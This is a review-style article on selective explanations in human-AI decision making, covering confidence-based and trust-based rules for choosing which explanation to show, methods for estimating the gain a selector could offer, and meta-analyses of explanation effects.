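# Selective explanations: choosing which AI explanation to show for each decision

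## What choosing explanations case by case means

In selective explanation, a program chooses which explanation of an AI's advice a person sees for each decision. Suppose a doctor who isn't a radiology specialist is reading a chest X-ray, and an AI system suggests pneumonia. The system could highlight the region of the image that most influenced its suggestion, show similar past X-rays, list other possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each, or describe the evidence for pneumonia in a sentence or two. It could also give no explanation. Designers usually make this choice once, so every doctor gets the same display for every patient. With selective explanation, a program chooses for each X-ray and each doctor, and adjusts its later choices based on how well the doctors decide. This is worthwhile only if people make better decisions than they would if they were always shown the best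 single display.

### Advice, explanations and reliance

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. The doctor's four displays are examples of common types of explanation. Highlighting uses feature attribution, which scores each part of the input (a word, a patch of an image, a field in a form) by how much it contributed to the AI's answer. On an image, the result is a heatmap, or saliency map. Similar training examples are cases the AI learned from that resemble the current one. Alternatives with confidence scores show how close the runner-up came. Written arguments have become more common with language models. Another type, the counterfactual explanation, describes a small change to the input that would have changed the answer. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that the model would have approved the loan with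 fewer recent credit inquiries.

Researchers can judge whether an explanation works by asking people how much they trust the system or by observing what they do with its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that observe behaviour. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour, and someone who distrusts a system may still have to use it. Overreliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

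Both definitions depend on how a decision turned out, and *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects to this. Two cases can look identical to the person deciding even though the AI is right in one and wrong in the other, so nobody could sensibly accept the advice in the first and reject it in the second. The paper instead defines reliance as appropriate when people accept advice wherever they can expect the AI to do better than they would. That seems right as a standard for blaming people. But improving a display requires something measurable, and over many cases the rates of overreliance and underreliance still show which display leads people to make more mistakes.

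A human-AI team reaches complementary performance when it does better than either the person or the AI alone. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and drafted AI teammates. On one kind of question, each team agreed on a guess, read the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first guesses were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly picked AI teammate. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, while someone who always knew which of the two AI systems to follow would have been right 77.6% of the time. The question writers had aimed for questions on which people and AI fail in different places, so the margin would probably be smaller in most workplaces. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that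 explanations rarely produce complementary performance.

### Why one explanation may not suit every case

Experiments disagree on whether explanations improve decisions. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, counted 13 studies of explanations and clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and in two the clinicians did worse than with an AI that gave no explanation. Explanations may have little effect, and the varied results may be noise around zero. Or explanations may help in some cases and hurt in others, in proportions that vary from study to study. If so, a program that could tell those cases apart could improve decisions.

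Some good evidence for the second story comes from chest X-rays. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 images with an AI system whose suggestions were right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Written explanations alone led participants to rely too much on the AI, and adding the heatmap reduced this. Three radiologists had also rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the diagnosis was right. Factually correct explanations of a wrong diagnosis led participants to agree with it. Poor explanations made their judgments worse when the diagnosis was correct, but could help them catch the error when it was wrong.

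The effect of an explanation changes from case to case, so a selector could help. But the effect depends on whether the AI is right and whether the explanation is sound, and at the moment of decision a selector can only estimate these from signs such as the AI's confidence. A hospital could also get some of the benefit without a selector by showing everybody both the heatmap and the text, which together were the most useful display overall.

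People also differ in how they use AI advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) found that doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Trust changes as people see how the advice turns out, so the same doctor may need different support an hour later. Skill may matter too. In the trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues ran, strong teams tended to rely on the AI too little and weak teams too much, though nine teams is a small sample.

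An explanation that reduces one of these errors can increase the other. Contrastive explanations, which set the reasons for the AI's answer against reasons for a different one, reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, according to earlier experiments summarised in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found more overreliance with written explanations than with highlights, which are easier to take in. Different types of explanation also help people notice different mistakes. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging from scans, one type let radiologists check single lesions but did not show the logic that led from lesions to a stage. Radiologists trusted the most in-depth type most, but it took more mental effort.

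A gain in accuracy does not by itself show that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but their effect on people's acceptance of the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

Showing every explanation can draw people's attention away from the decision itself. The eye-tracking study in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that when explanations were on the screen, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on. They liked having the explanations, but neither their acceptance of the advice nor their confidence changed significantly.

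### Three meanings of "selective explanations"

Three groups of researchers have used almost the same name for different things. In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) use it for choosing among whole explanations, as in the doctor's case. Their selector, the program that makes the choice, turns each explanation on or off, so it may show three explanations for one question and none for the next. Each combination is a configuration. A fixed explanation is the same configuration shown to every user in every case, and a selector has to beat the best fixed explanation, the one with which human-AI teams perform best. Feng and Boyd-Graber trained their selector while people played the trivia game Quizbowl. They used a contextual bandit, a method that picks one option for the situation at hand, observes only that option's result, and improves its later picks.

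*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses one type of explanation and chooses which parts of it to show. The approach is based on how people explain things to each other. Someone explaining a car crash mentions the unexpected lane change and leaves out dozens of other causes, whereas AI explanations aren't selective in this way. In the test task, an AI model judged whether a film review was positive or negative and highlighted the ten words that most influenced its judgment. These could include words like "this" and "to", which don't help a reader understand the judgment. To filter out such words, people first marked the relevant words in ten sample reviews. A small statistical model learned from their marks to predict which highlighted words readers would find irrelevant in new reviews, and the program greyed those words out.

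In the first study, with 118 participants, each person's marks shaped the highlights they saw. Accuracy did not improve significantly, and overreliance did not fall. Participants found the AI more useful and easier to understand, but they also found the task more mentally demanding. They all judged the same 20 reviews, and their mistakes were concentrated on two of them, so the result may not apply to other reviews.

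The second study, with 161 participants, used the pooled votes of earlier participants instead of each person's own marks. On randomly drawn reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8% and overreliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. On the old set of 20 reviews, there was again no significant change.

The gain on random reviews is real, but the choice of reviews exaggerates it. Lai and colleagues picked them so that the AI was wrong in half, while the model's ordinary error rate was about 15%. Their figures imply that participants accepted correct advice about 94% of the time with the plain highlights and 95% with the greyed-out version. If people behaved the same way at the ordinary error rate, accuracy would rise from roughly 88% to 91%, a gain of about 3 points instead of the study's 7. Because the program in the second study greyed out the same words for every participant and in every review,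 its display counts as a fixed explanation, which a selector in Feng and Boyd-Graber's sense could include among its options.

Another paper with the same title, *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024), is about the computation needed to produce Shapley values, a standard kind of feature score. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the AI's output when that feature joins a set of the others, taken over all possible sets. With d features, the exact calculation takes 2^d runs of the AI model, which is 4,096 runs for 12 features and about 3 × 10^17 for 58, the numbers of features in two of the paper's datasets. A Monte Carlo estimate reduces the number of runs by sampling only some of the sets. Another option is an amortized explainer, a second model trained to predict all the scores in a single run. It takes very little computation to run, but its scores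 are sometimes far off.

Their method spends the extra computation only where the cheap scores look unreliable. For each input x, the program calculates an uncertainty s(x). One way to get it is to train the cheap explainer several times from different random starting points and measure how far the copies disagree. Another is to train a model that predicts the error directly. If s(x) is no higher than a threshold t, the user gets the cheap scores. Above the threshold, the user gets a blend:

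λ(x) × cheap scores + (1 − λ(x)) × Monte Carlo scores

The weight λ(x) is the value that brought the blend closest, in squared error, to a more careful estimate on earlier inputs with similar uncertainty. The threshold t sets the share of inputs explained using only the scores that take little compute.

In tests on four datasets, the uncertainty estimates identified the bad explanations to varying degrees. For a classifier of toxic language, the mean squared error of the quickly computed scores was 0.032 over all inputs and under 0.007 for the half with the lowest estimated uncertainty. For a model predicting which news articles readers would share, it fell only from 0.032 to 0.025. Using the blend for just 20% of inputs improved the worst explanations on every dataset. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured closeness to the exact scores and had no human users, so they did not test whether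 more exact scores lead people to better decisions.

### Choosing an explanation and choosing who decides

A selector changes what a person sees but leaves the decision with that person. Gor and colleagues distinguish delegation, where people hand the decision to the AI, from adoption, where they read the AI's advice before deciding what to do with it. Their tournaments included both. On some questions, an AI teammate could answer on its own unless the team had muted it beforehand, so the team had to decide without knowing what the AI would answer. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, which captured 79% of the greatest possible gain, although only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment. An explanation of the AI's answer can't inform that kind of decision because it comes afterward, but it can matter for adoption. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation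 cited specific clues from the question, though this is a correlation, since nobody varied the explanations at random.

Feng and Boyd-Graber make the same distinction, contrasting their selector with a program by Gao and colleagues that decides whether a person or the AI should handle each case. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because one of the explanations in their own system, Autopilot, tells the player whether to answer now or wait. A player who always obeyed it would only be carrying out the AI's decisions, which Feng and Boyd-Graber call "soft" delegation. They also concede that a distracted or overloaded person might do better to let the AI take over. If the AI alone outperforms people under every configuration, the team may still do worse than the AI even with a perfect selector, and whoever runs the system then has to ask why a person is making the decision.

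## Rules written by hand for when to show which explanation

The simplest selector is an if-then rule. A designer picks something the program can measure, such as the AI's confidence, sets a threshold, and decides in advance what people will see on either side of it. The program doesn't learn from people's decisions. Such a rule is easy to build and check, so it makes sense to try one before training a selector. If the rule captures most of the possible gain, a learned selector can add little.

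### A rule that follows the AI's confidence

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested a rule of this kind on a large scale. They started from a weakness in several earlier studies, where explanations had raised people's accuracy but the AI would have done better on its own. For example, when people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

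Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered multiple-choice reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In pilot studies, unassisted people were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions. In the main study, the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 per condition remained after screening. Each participant judged 50 reviews or answered 20 LSAT questions, and learned after each one whether they were right. They earned more for correct answers, and reviewers who got more than 90% right received an extra bonus, which they could not get just by copying the AI.

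One group worked alone. Everyone else saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some saw nothing more. Others also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, which for reviews meant highlighted words. A further group saw explanations of the AI's top two answers, so that a review had its positive and its negative words highlighted in different colours. The last display followed the rule:

*If the AI's confidence is above the threshold, explain only its answer. If not, explain the runner-up as well.*

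The idea came from a pilot study in which explaining only the AI's answer worked better when the AI was right, and explaining both answers worked better when it was wrong. A program can't determine which case applies, but AI systems tend to make more mistakes when their confidence is low, so the rule depends on confidence. For the reviews, Bansal and colleagues set the threshold at the AI's median confidence, about 89%. They also ran a version in which one of them picked the highlighted phrases by hand, in case the program's highlights were too poor to be useful. For the LSAT, they found no program that could produce reasonable explanations, so they wrote the explanations themselves with the help of a test-preparation book.

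The teams were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, participants who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. But adding explanations did not improve accuracy. Explaining the AI's answer gave 88%, and the adaptive rule did not differ significantly from showing confidence alone on beer reviews (p = .31), book reviews (p = .28) or the LSAT (p = .87). The hand-picked phrases made no significant difference either. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) later estimated the rule's effect at +1 percentage point on book reviews and −1 on beer reviews, with 95% confidence intervals that stay within 2 points of zero. Any benefit on book reviews was therefore probably small.

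On the beer reviews and the LSAT, seeing an explanation of the AI's answer made participants more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's mistakes, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. As intended, people under the adaptive rule agreed with the AI less often on low-confidence cases than people who saw only the explanation of its answer, but accuracy barely changed.

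Part of the reason is that the AI was usually right even when its confidence was low. It made eight errors in each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them fell in the low-confidence half, so the rule caught nearly all of them. But the AI was right on the other 18 reviews in that half. If people trust it less across all 25, they have more than twice as many chances to reject good advice as bad. They gain only if they can tell the 7 wrong answers from the 18 right ones, and seeing arguments for both answers may not be enough for that. The eighth error was in the high-confidence half, where the display argued only for the wrong answer.

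*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers similar evidence from a reanalysis of the LSAT results. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which a rule that only raises or lowers reliance can't do much to fix.

Another reason to expect little from this rule is that participants could already see the AI's confidence, the number that triggered it. Bansal and colleagues read 409 participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI, and 90 mentioned its confidence. About a quarter of those 90 distrusted the advice when confidence fell below a cut-off of their own, which averaged 83% for beer reviews and 89% for book reviews. These cut-offs were close to the program's threshold, so for these people the rule repeated a warning they were already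 acting on.

Participants liked the rule more than its results justified. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked version found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw confidence alone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar gap between participants' impressions and their performance. Once explanations appeared, participants' average confidence in their answers rose from 3.61 to 3.81, but they were no more accurate than with the AI's prediction alone.

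### Rules that follow the user's trust

The confidence rule treats every user alike, while Srinivasan and Thomason's rule depends on how much the user trusts the AI. Doctors in their study tended to overrely on the AI when their trust was high and underrely on it when their trust was low, so a person's trust is some evidence of which mistake they are likely to make next. When trust is low, the program shows a supporting explanation, which gives reasons why the AI's answer is right. When trust is high, it shows a counter-explanation, which gives reasons why the answer may be wrong. When trust is in between, it shows only the answer and the AI's confidence.

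Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. A rating below 5 triggered a supporting explanation on the next problem, and a rating above 8 triggered a counter-explanation. University graduates answered school science questions with two options (30 participants per condition), and doctors chose among four diagnoses (20 per condition).

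In most of the experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason simulated the AI by drawing a confidence between 50% and 95% and making the advice correct with that probability. In one version of the science task, they made the AI overconfident. The language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations, instructed to argue convincingly for a given option even if it was wrong.

They tested each half of the rule against showing no explanation and against showing the same explanation every time. Showing supporting explanations when trust was low reduced underreliance by 13–31% and improved accuracy by 10–19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. Showing the same explanation on every problem helped less, and doctors who always saw supporting explanations made worse decisions than doctors who saw none.

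Using both halves of the rule in a single session gave higher accuracy than using either half alone. In a final experiment, people answered science questions with help from a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. When trust was low or high, the rule raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8%. Underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%.

These effects are much larger than any in the study of reviews and LSAT questions, but they apply only to the small part of decisions where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's and trust was low or high. If, for example, a fifth of all decisions met those conditions, a gain of 9.4 points on them would be just under 2 points overall. That is about the largest gain possible on the book reviews according to the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, so the two results may be closer than they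 look.

Leaving out the problems on which people and the AI agreed could also hide some harm. When a trusting participant and the AI both had the right answer, the participant was still shown reasons to doubt it. Srinivasan and Thomason left out these cases because people almost always keep their answer when the AI agrees, but they had observed this in a preliminary study that showed no explanations.

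People with low trust in one group may also differ from those with low trust in another, because the display affects trust after random assignment has made the groups similar. In addition, someone whose trust stays low throughout counts many times. Averaging by participant gave similar trends, but most of those comparisons included fewer than ten people.

Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. Participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering whenever a supporting explanation appeared. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause at moments of high trust reduced overreliance without any explanation. At low trust, a 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not help, so delay alone probably doesn't account for the effect of supporting explanations. Nobody in these experiments saw a supporting explanation and a counter-explanation together on every problem, which would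 be an obvious comparison for the full rule.

Outside an experiment, the main difficulty is knowing how much someone trusts the AI. Few people would rate their trust after every decision, and a doctor may not learn the correct diagnosis for weeks. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each session, using formulas such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems or a running average of its successes and failures. On new participants, the best of these correlated at 0.51 with reported trust. They also used the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, to measure how well each formula detected moments of low or high trust. No formula scored above 0.5, where a perfect detector would score 1.

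A program could instead monitor what people do, without estimating their trust. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), 116 participants looked for potholes with a simulated drone whose automatic inspection could become more or less reliable with the weather. A program monitored when participants relied on the automatic inspection and showed them a cue to reconsider when that reliance seemed inappropriate. The cues improved both trust and team performance, according to the review of earlier work in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*. They did not explain any particular answer, but the same trigger could control when to show explanations.

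Some evidence supports tracking individuals this way. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), each person's rate of overreliance stayed stable throughout the study, while personality tests barely predicted it. A program would therefore have to track someone's work for a while before it could adapt to them.

### A rule that compares the person with the AI

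Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, raise a different objection to confidence rules. If the AI is 60% likely to be right about a case and the person only 50%, a rule that encourages doubt whenever the AI's confidence is low would push the person toward the answer less likely to be right. Ma and colleagues instead compare the two probabilities for each case. They use the AI's confidence as its probability, after checking that it matches how often the AI is right, but the person's probability is harder to estimate.

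Their participants judged from someone's age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each first judged 20 cases alone. The program fitted a decision tree to those answers and turned it into a list of if-then rules, which the participant could correct. For a new case, it then looked up the ten most similar cases with known answers, used the participant's rules to predict what they would have said about each, and checked how often they would have been right:

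estimated chance of being right = average over the ten cases of [w × c + (1 − w) × 0.5], where w = 2 / (2 + d)

Here c is 1 if the predicted answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and d is the distance between the old case and the new one. As d grows, the old case's contribution moves from c towards 0.5, the chance of being right by coin flip. If all ten cases are at distance 2, then w is 0.5, and a participant whose rules get eight of them right has an estimated chance of answering correctly of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%.

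The estimate is rough but useful. In a check with 30 people, the corrected rules predicted 80.7% of their later answers, and the average estimate correlated with their actual accuracy at 0.48. In another small test, people's own confidence showed no significant correlation with their accuracy. When Ma and colleagues examined cases where only the person or only the AI was right, comparing the two probabilities identified the right one 76.4% of the time, against 66.7% for following the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%.

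The main experiment had 289 valid participants in five groups and an AI that was right 70% of the time. People working alone were right 72.1% of the time, and seeing the AI's answer and confidence left them at 72.0%. Three groups used the new estimate:

- One saw both probabilities on the screen in every case, and reached 75.8%.
- In another, the program made participants answer before seeing the AI's advice whenever it rated them as more likely to be right. They reached 76.7%.
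- The last group always saw a feature-attribution explanation, but the program hid the AI's answer whenever it rated the participant as more likely to be right. They reached 75.4%.

Only the group that sometimes answered first differed significantly from the group that saw the AI's confidence (p = .027, against .078 for each of the others). The improvement came mainly from people rejecting wrong advice more often, and how often they accepted correct advice didn't change significantly. But often hiding the AI's answer seemed to make participants more sceptical of it, and they did worse than people who saw its confidence on cases where the AI was right but unsure.

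None of these rules chooses between explanations. Ma and colleagues suggest showing an explanation only when the AI is more likely to be right than the person, but they didn't test this. Their results are better evidence for the estimate than for switching displays, because the group that saw both probabilities in the same layout every time scored within a point of the group whose workflow changed. No group always answered first, so it is unclear whether the program chose the right moments or people benefited from thinking for themselves.

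### Why one rule failed and another helped

The comparison groups in these experiments all saw roughly the same information, the AI's answer and its confidence, but some had more room for improvement than others. The beer reviewers were already right 89% of the time, better than either the people or the AI alone. In the income task, the AI's advice hadn't helped, so there was more for a rule to improve. The trust experiments measured success when people were most likely to make mistakes. But room for improvement isn't enough, since the LSAT participants had plenty of it and the confidence rule didn't help them either.

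The results may also differ because of when people saw the AI's answer. In the review and LSAT experiments, they saw it before forming their own, which Bansal and colleagues suspect made it hard to think independently. In the trust experiments everyone answered first, and the most successful version of Ma and colleagues' rule worked by making people answer first. The confidence rule is worth testing again with people who commit to an answer before seeing the advice. The type of task is a less promising explanation. Highlights in a beer review mark words the reader can already see, whereas a written explanation of a science question can supply a missing fact, such as why water dissolves salt. But the LSAT participants also got written arguments, carefully prepared by people, and did no better with them.

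The most important difference seems to be what triggers the rule. People could already see the AI's confidence on the screen, so a rule that followed it gave them little new information. But people are bad at judging their own chance of being right on a given case, and few would notice that high trust in the AI was making them careless. A program that can estimate that chance or their level of trust can therefore provide information they lack.

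Still, a rule that uses only the person's trust or only the AI's confidence misses part of the problem. Trust indicates which way a person is likely to err, but not whether this particular advice is wrong, so a trusting doctor gets counter-arguments to good and bad diagnoses alike. The AI's confidence gives some indication of whether the advice is right, but a rule based on it alone ignores how much the doctor trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest using both, for example by arguing against the AI only when the doctor's trust is high and the AI is unsure.

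Badly timed explanations can also annoy people. Participants in *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations on very small devices, preferred explanations that were always there to ones that came and went at the wrong moments. The paper calls for better ways to detect when the AI is mistaken.

Each added condition needs another threshold, and designers usually have little evidence for choosing one. Bansal and colleagues used the median confidence because it split their reviews evenly, and left finding a better value to later work. Srinivasan and Thomason chose thresholds of 5 and 8 by looking at how reliance varied with trust in a preliminary study. With two signals and four possible displays, a designer would already have to guess which display to show for each combination of signal values.

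## Estimating how much a better choice could gain

Training a selector takes many decisions by real users, some of whom will see poor explanations during training. A designer can first estimate how much a perfect selector could improve on the best fixed explanation, and skip the training if the gain would be too small.

### Available gain

The available gain is the difference between always showing the best explanation for each case and always showing the best fixed explanation. Let a(x, e) be the share of people who decide case x correctly when they see explanation e, with "no explanation" counted as one of the options. Then:

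available gain = average over cases of [highest a(x, e) for that case] − highest of [average of a(x, e) over cases]

The first term is the average when the best explanation is chosen for each case, and the second is the best average from showing the same explanation in every case. The two terms are equal when one explanation is best or tied for best in every case, and then no selector can help.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a designer is choosing between highlights and a list of alternative answers. The AI is confident in 60% of cases and unsure in the rest, and the team's accuracy looks like this:

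| Display | AI confident (60% of cases) | AI unsure (40% of cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights every time | 86% | 58% | 74.8% |
| Alternatives every time | 80% | 70% | 76.0% |
| The better display for each case | 86% | 70% | 79.6% |

The best fixed explanation is the list of alternatives, and choosing the best explanation for each case instead would gain 79.6 − 76.0 = 3.6 points. Showing alternatives is the wrong choice in 60% of cases and lowers the result by 6 points in those cases, so the overall loss is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points, which matches the available gain.

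A program can read the AI's confidence directly, so it would make no mistakes here, but many useful distinctions are harder to detect. If a selector misclassified a fifth of cases, it would show the worse display in those cases, where accuracy averages 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 58 = 71.2%. Its overall accuracy would be 0.8 × 79.6 + 0.2 × 71.2 = 77.9%, losing nearly half of the available gain. If it misclassified more than about 43% of cases, it would do worse than showing alternatives every time.

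A selector can help only if the best explanation changes from case to case, not just the size of each explanation's effect. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes earlier experiments on two tasks, one with tabular data and one with text. Highlights ranked below the control condition on the tabular task and above it on the text task, but similar examples ranked first on both. Choosing between these displays by task would therefore have gained nothing over always showing similar examples.

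Small samples make the available gain look larger than it is. Suppose two displays work equally well on every case, with people right 75% of the time, and 20 people judge each of 50 cases with each display. On most cases, one display or the other will look better by chance. Picking the apparent winner for each case would suggest a gain of nearly 5 percentage points, though the true gain is zero. To avoid this, a designer can pick the winners using half of the participants and measure accuracy with those displays on the other half. Grouping cases into a few types, as in the table, also reduces the noise, but the estimate then covers only the gain from choosing a display for each type.

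### Three values of an explanation

Measuring a(x, e) requires testing every explanation on people. Guo and colleagues offer a way to learn something before those tests. They treat an explanation as information for a particular decision and define three values for it. The designer first lists the possible actions, the possible truths and a score for each combination. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while not ordering one scores 0.5 either way.

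The first value uses an imaginary ideal user, who knows exactly how the available information relates to the truth and always picks the action with the highest expected score:

theoretic value = ideal user's score with all the information about the case − ideal user's score knowing only how common each truth is

Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate this value at about 0.12 for the biopsy decision, roughly a quarter of the score obtained without any information about the patient.

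The explanation doesn't appear in this formula. A program computes highlights or similar examples from the case and the AI's prediction, so an ideal user who already has both learns nothing new from the explanation. Every display gives that user the same accuracy, so choosing between displays gains nothing. Explanations can help only because real people miss things in the case, and a selector is useful only if different displays make up for different oversights.

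The second value takes account of what people already know. Researchers first record people's decisions without the explanation, and then work out how well the ideal user could do from those decisions alone:

human-complementary value = ideal user's score with all the information about the case − ideal user's score with only people's decisions

The same method can measure what one explanation contributes, by giving the ideal user the explanation as well as people's decisions. Suppose half the correct answers in a yes-or-no task are "yes", and people are right 75% of the time whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". An ideal user who sees only their answers will copy them and also get 75%. If seeing the highlights as well raises this to 85%, the highlights contain information that people weren't using, and it is worth 10 percentage points of accuracy. If the highlights only mark words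 that people had already noticed, the figure stays at 75%.

The third value, the behavioural value, is real people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it, ideally measured in an experiment that assigns explanations at random.

The first two values are hard to estimate for text and images. Nearly every review, for example, is unique, so an ideal user who had memorised the data would seem to make perfect decisions. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and accept a grouping only if the ideal user does about as well on new data. The estimated values depend on that grouping, and a coarse grouping can miss details that a careful reader would use.

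### Reanalysis of two studies

Guo and colleagues applied this method to two earlier studies in which people decided with an AI's help. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The other was the study by Bansal and colleagues, including its confidence rule. The behavioural values, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
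|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlights | +10 (7 to 13) |
| | Two similar examples | +8 (4 to 11) |
| | Random highlights | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | AI's answer explained | +1 (0 to 2) |
| | Top two answers explained | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| | Confidence rule | +1 (0 to 2) |
| | Highlights picked by a person | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| Beer reviews | AI's answer explained | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| | Top two answers explained | −2 (−3 to −1) |
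| | Confidence rule | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| | Highlights picked by a person | 0 (−1 to 1) |

People were poor at spotting fake reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, which left a lot to gain. The highlights and examples each contained between 26% and 39% of the information missing from people's decisions, and both improved accuracy.

For the book and beer reviews, the explanations also contained information about the right answer, but people were already using almost all of it. The one exception was the explanation of the AI's answer on book reviews. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted the disappointing results before anyone ran the study. The lack of unused information also helps explain why the confidence rule failed, since it switched between two displays that both gave people little new information.

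The random highlights contained no information about whether a review was fake, yet they raised accuracy by 7 points. Perhaps they made people more willing to follow an AI that was much better at the task than they were. If so, most of the benefit of the real highlights may have come from the same effect, and simply telling people the AI's accuracy might have helped as much. A low human-complementary value is therefore a reason to expect little benefit from an explanation, but it doesn't rule one out.

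### What the gaps mean for a designer

If the theoretic value is small, even an ideal user would do barely better than someone who gave the same answer every time. Neither a better explanation nor a selector will help much, so the designer can stop there.

If the theoretic value is large but the human-complementary value is small, people already use most of the useful information in the case. They may need new information, such as another medical test, more than a different presentation of the information they have.

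A selector is most promising when the human-complementary value is large but the behavioural value of every fixed explanation is small. People are then missing information that none of the explanations gives them on average. If the explanations don't contain this information, the designer needs a new type of explanation. If they contain it but people don't use it, training or a clearer layout might help. A selector would help if each explanation works in some cases and fails in others.

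Guo and colleagues found a gap of the second kind in a test where a language model stood in for the human. It judged whether another model's training data included toxic comments, using a list of the features most active inside that model. The first three features contained nearly all the useful information, but showing them improved the judgments by only 2 points. Showing five improved them by 4 points, still well below what an ideal user could have achieved.

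The behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value when people without an explanation do worse than someone who knows only how common each answer is. Telling people these frequencies may then be enough to improve their decisions.

Guo and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot in which nobody sees an explanation. For someone considering a selector, the pilot also shows which cases people get wrong and how much their accuracy could improve. On the beer reviews, people were already right 89% of the time without explanations, so no choice of explanations could have added more than 11 percentage points.

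Researchers have also tried using AI models in place of people in such pilots. On the text task in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, the models were so accurate without advice that explanations had little room to help them. A designer can't use models like that to find out where people will struggle.

### Average effects of fixed explanations

A designer who hasn't run a pilot study might look to the average effect in earlier experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

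Explanations made no significant difference to either result. The advantage over people alone was 0.62 in experiments where the AI explained its output and 0.65 in those where it didn't. Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, the figures were −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. But these are mostly comparisons between different experiments, and researchers may have added explanations to harder tasks or weaker AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

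*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It is a meta-analysis of studies that randomly gave some participants AI advice with an explanation and others the advice alone. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by g = 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a gain of just under 1 point. The effect was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The true average is therefore probably small and could be zero.

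Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Designers can't use these averages to choose the best fixed explanation and have to find it for their particular task.

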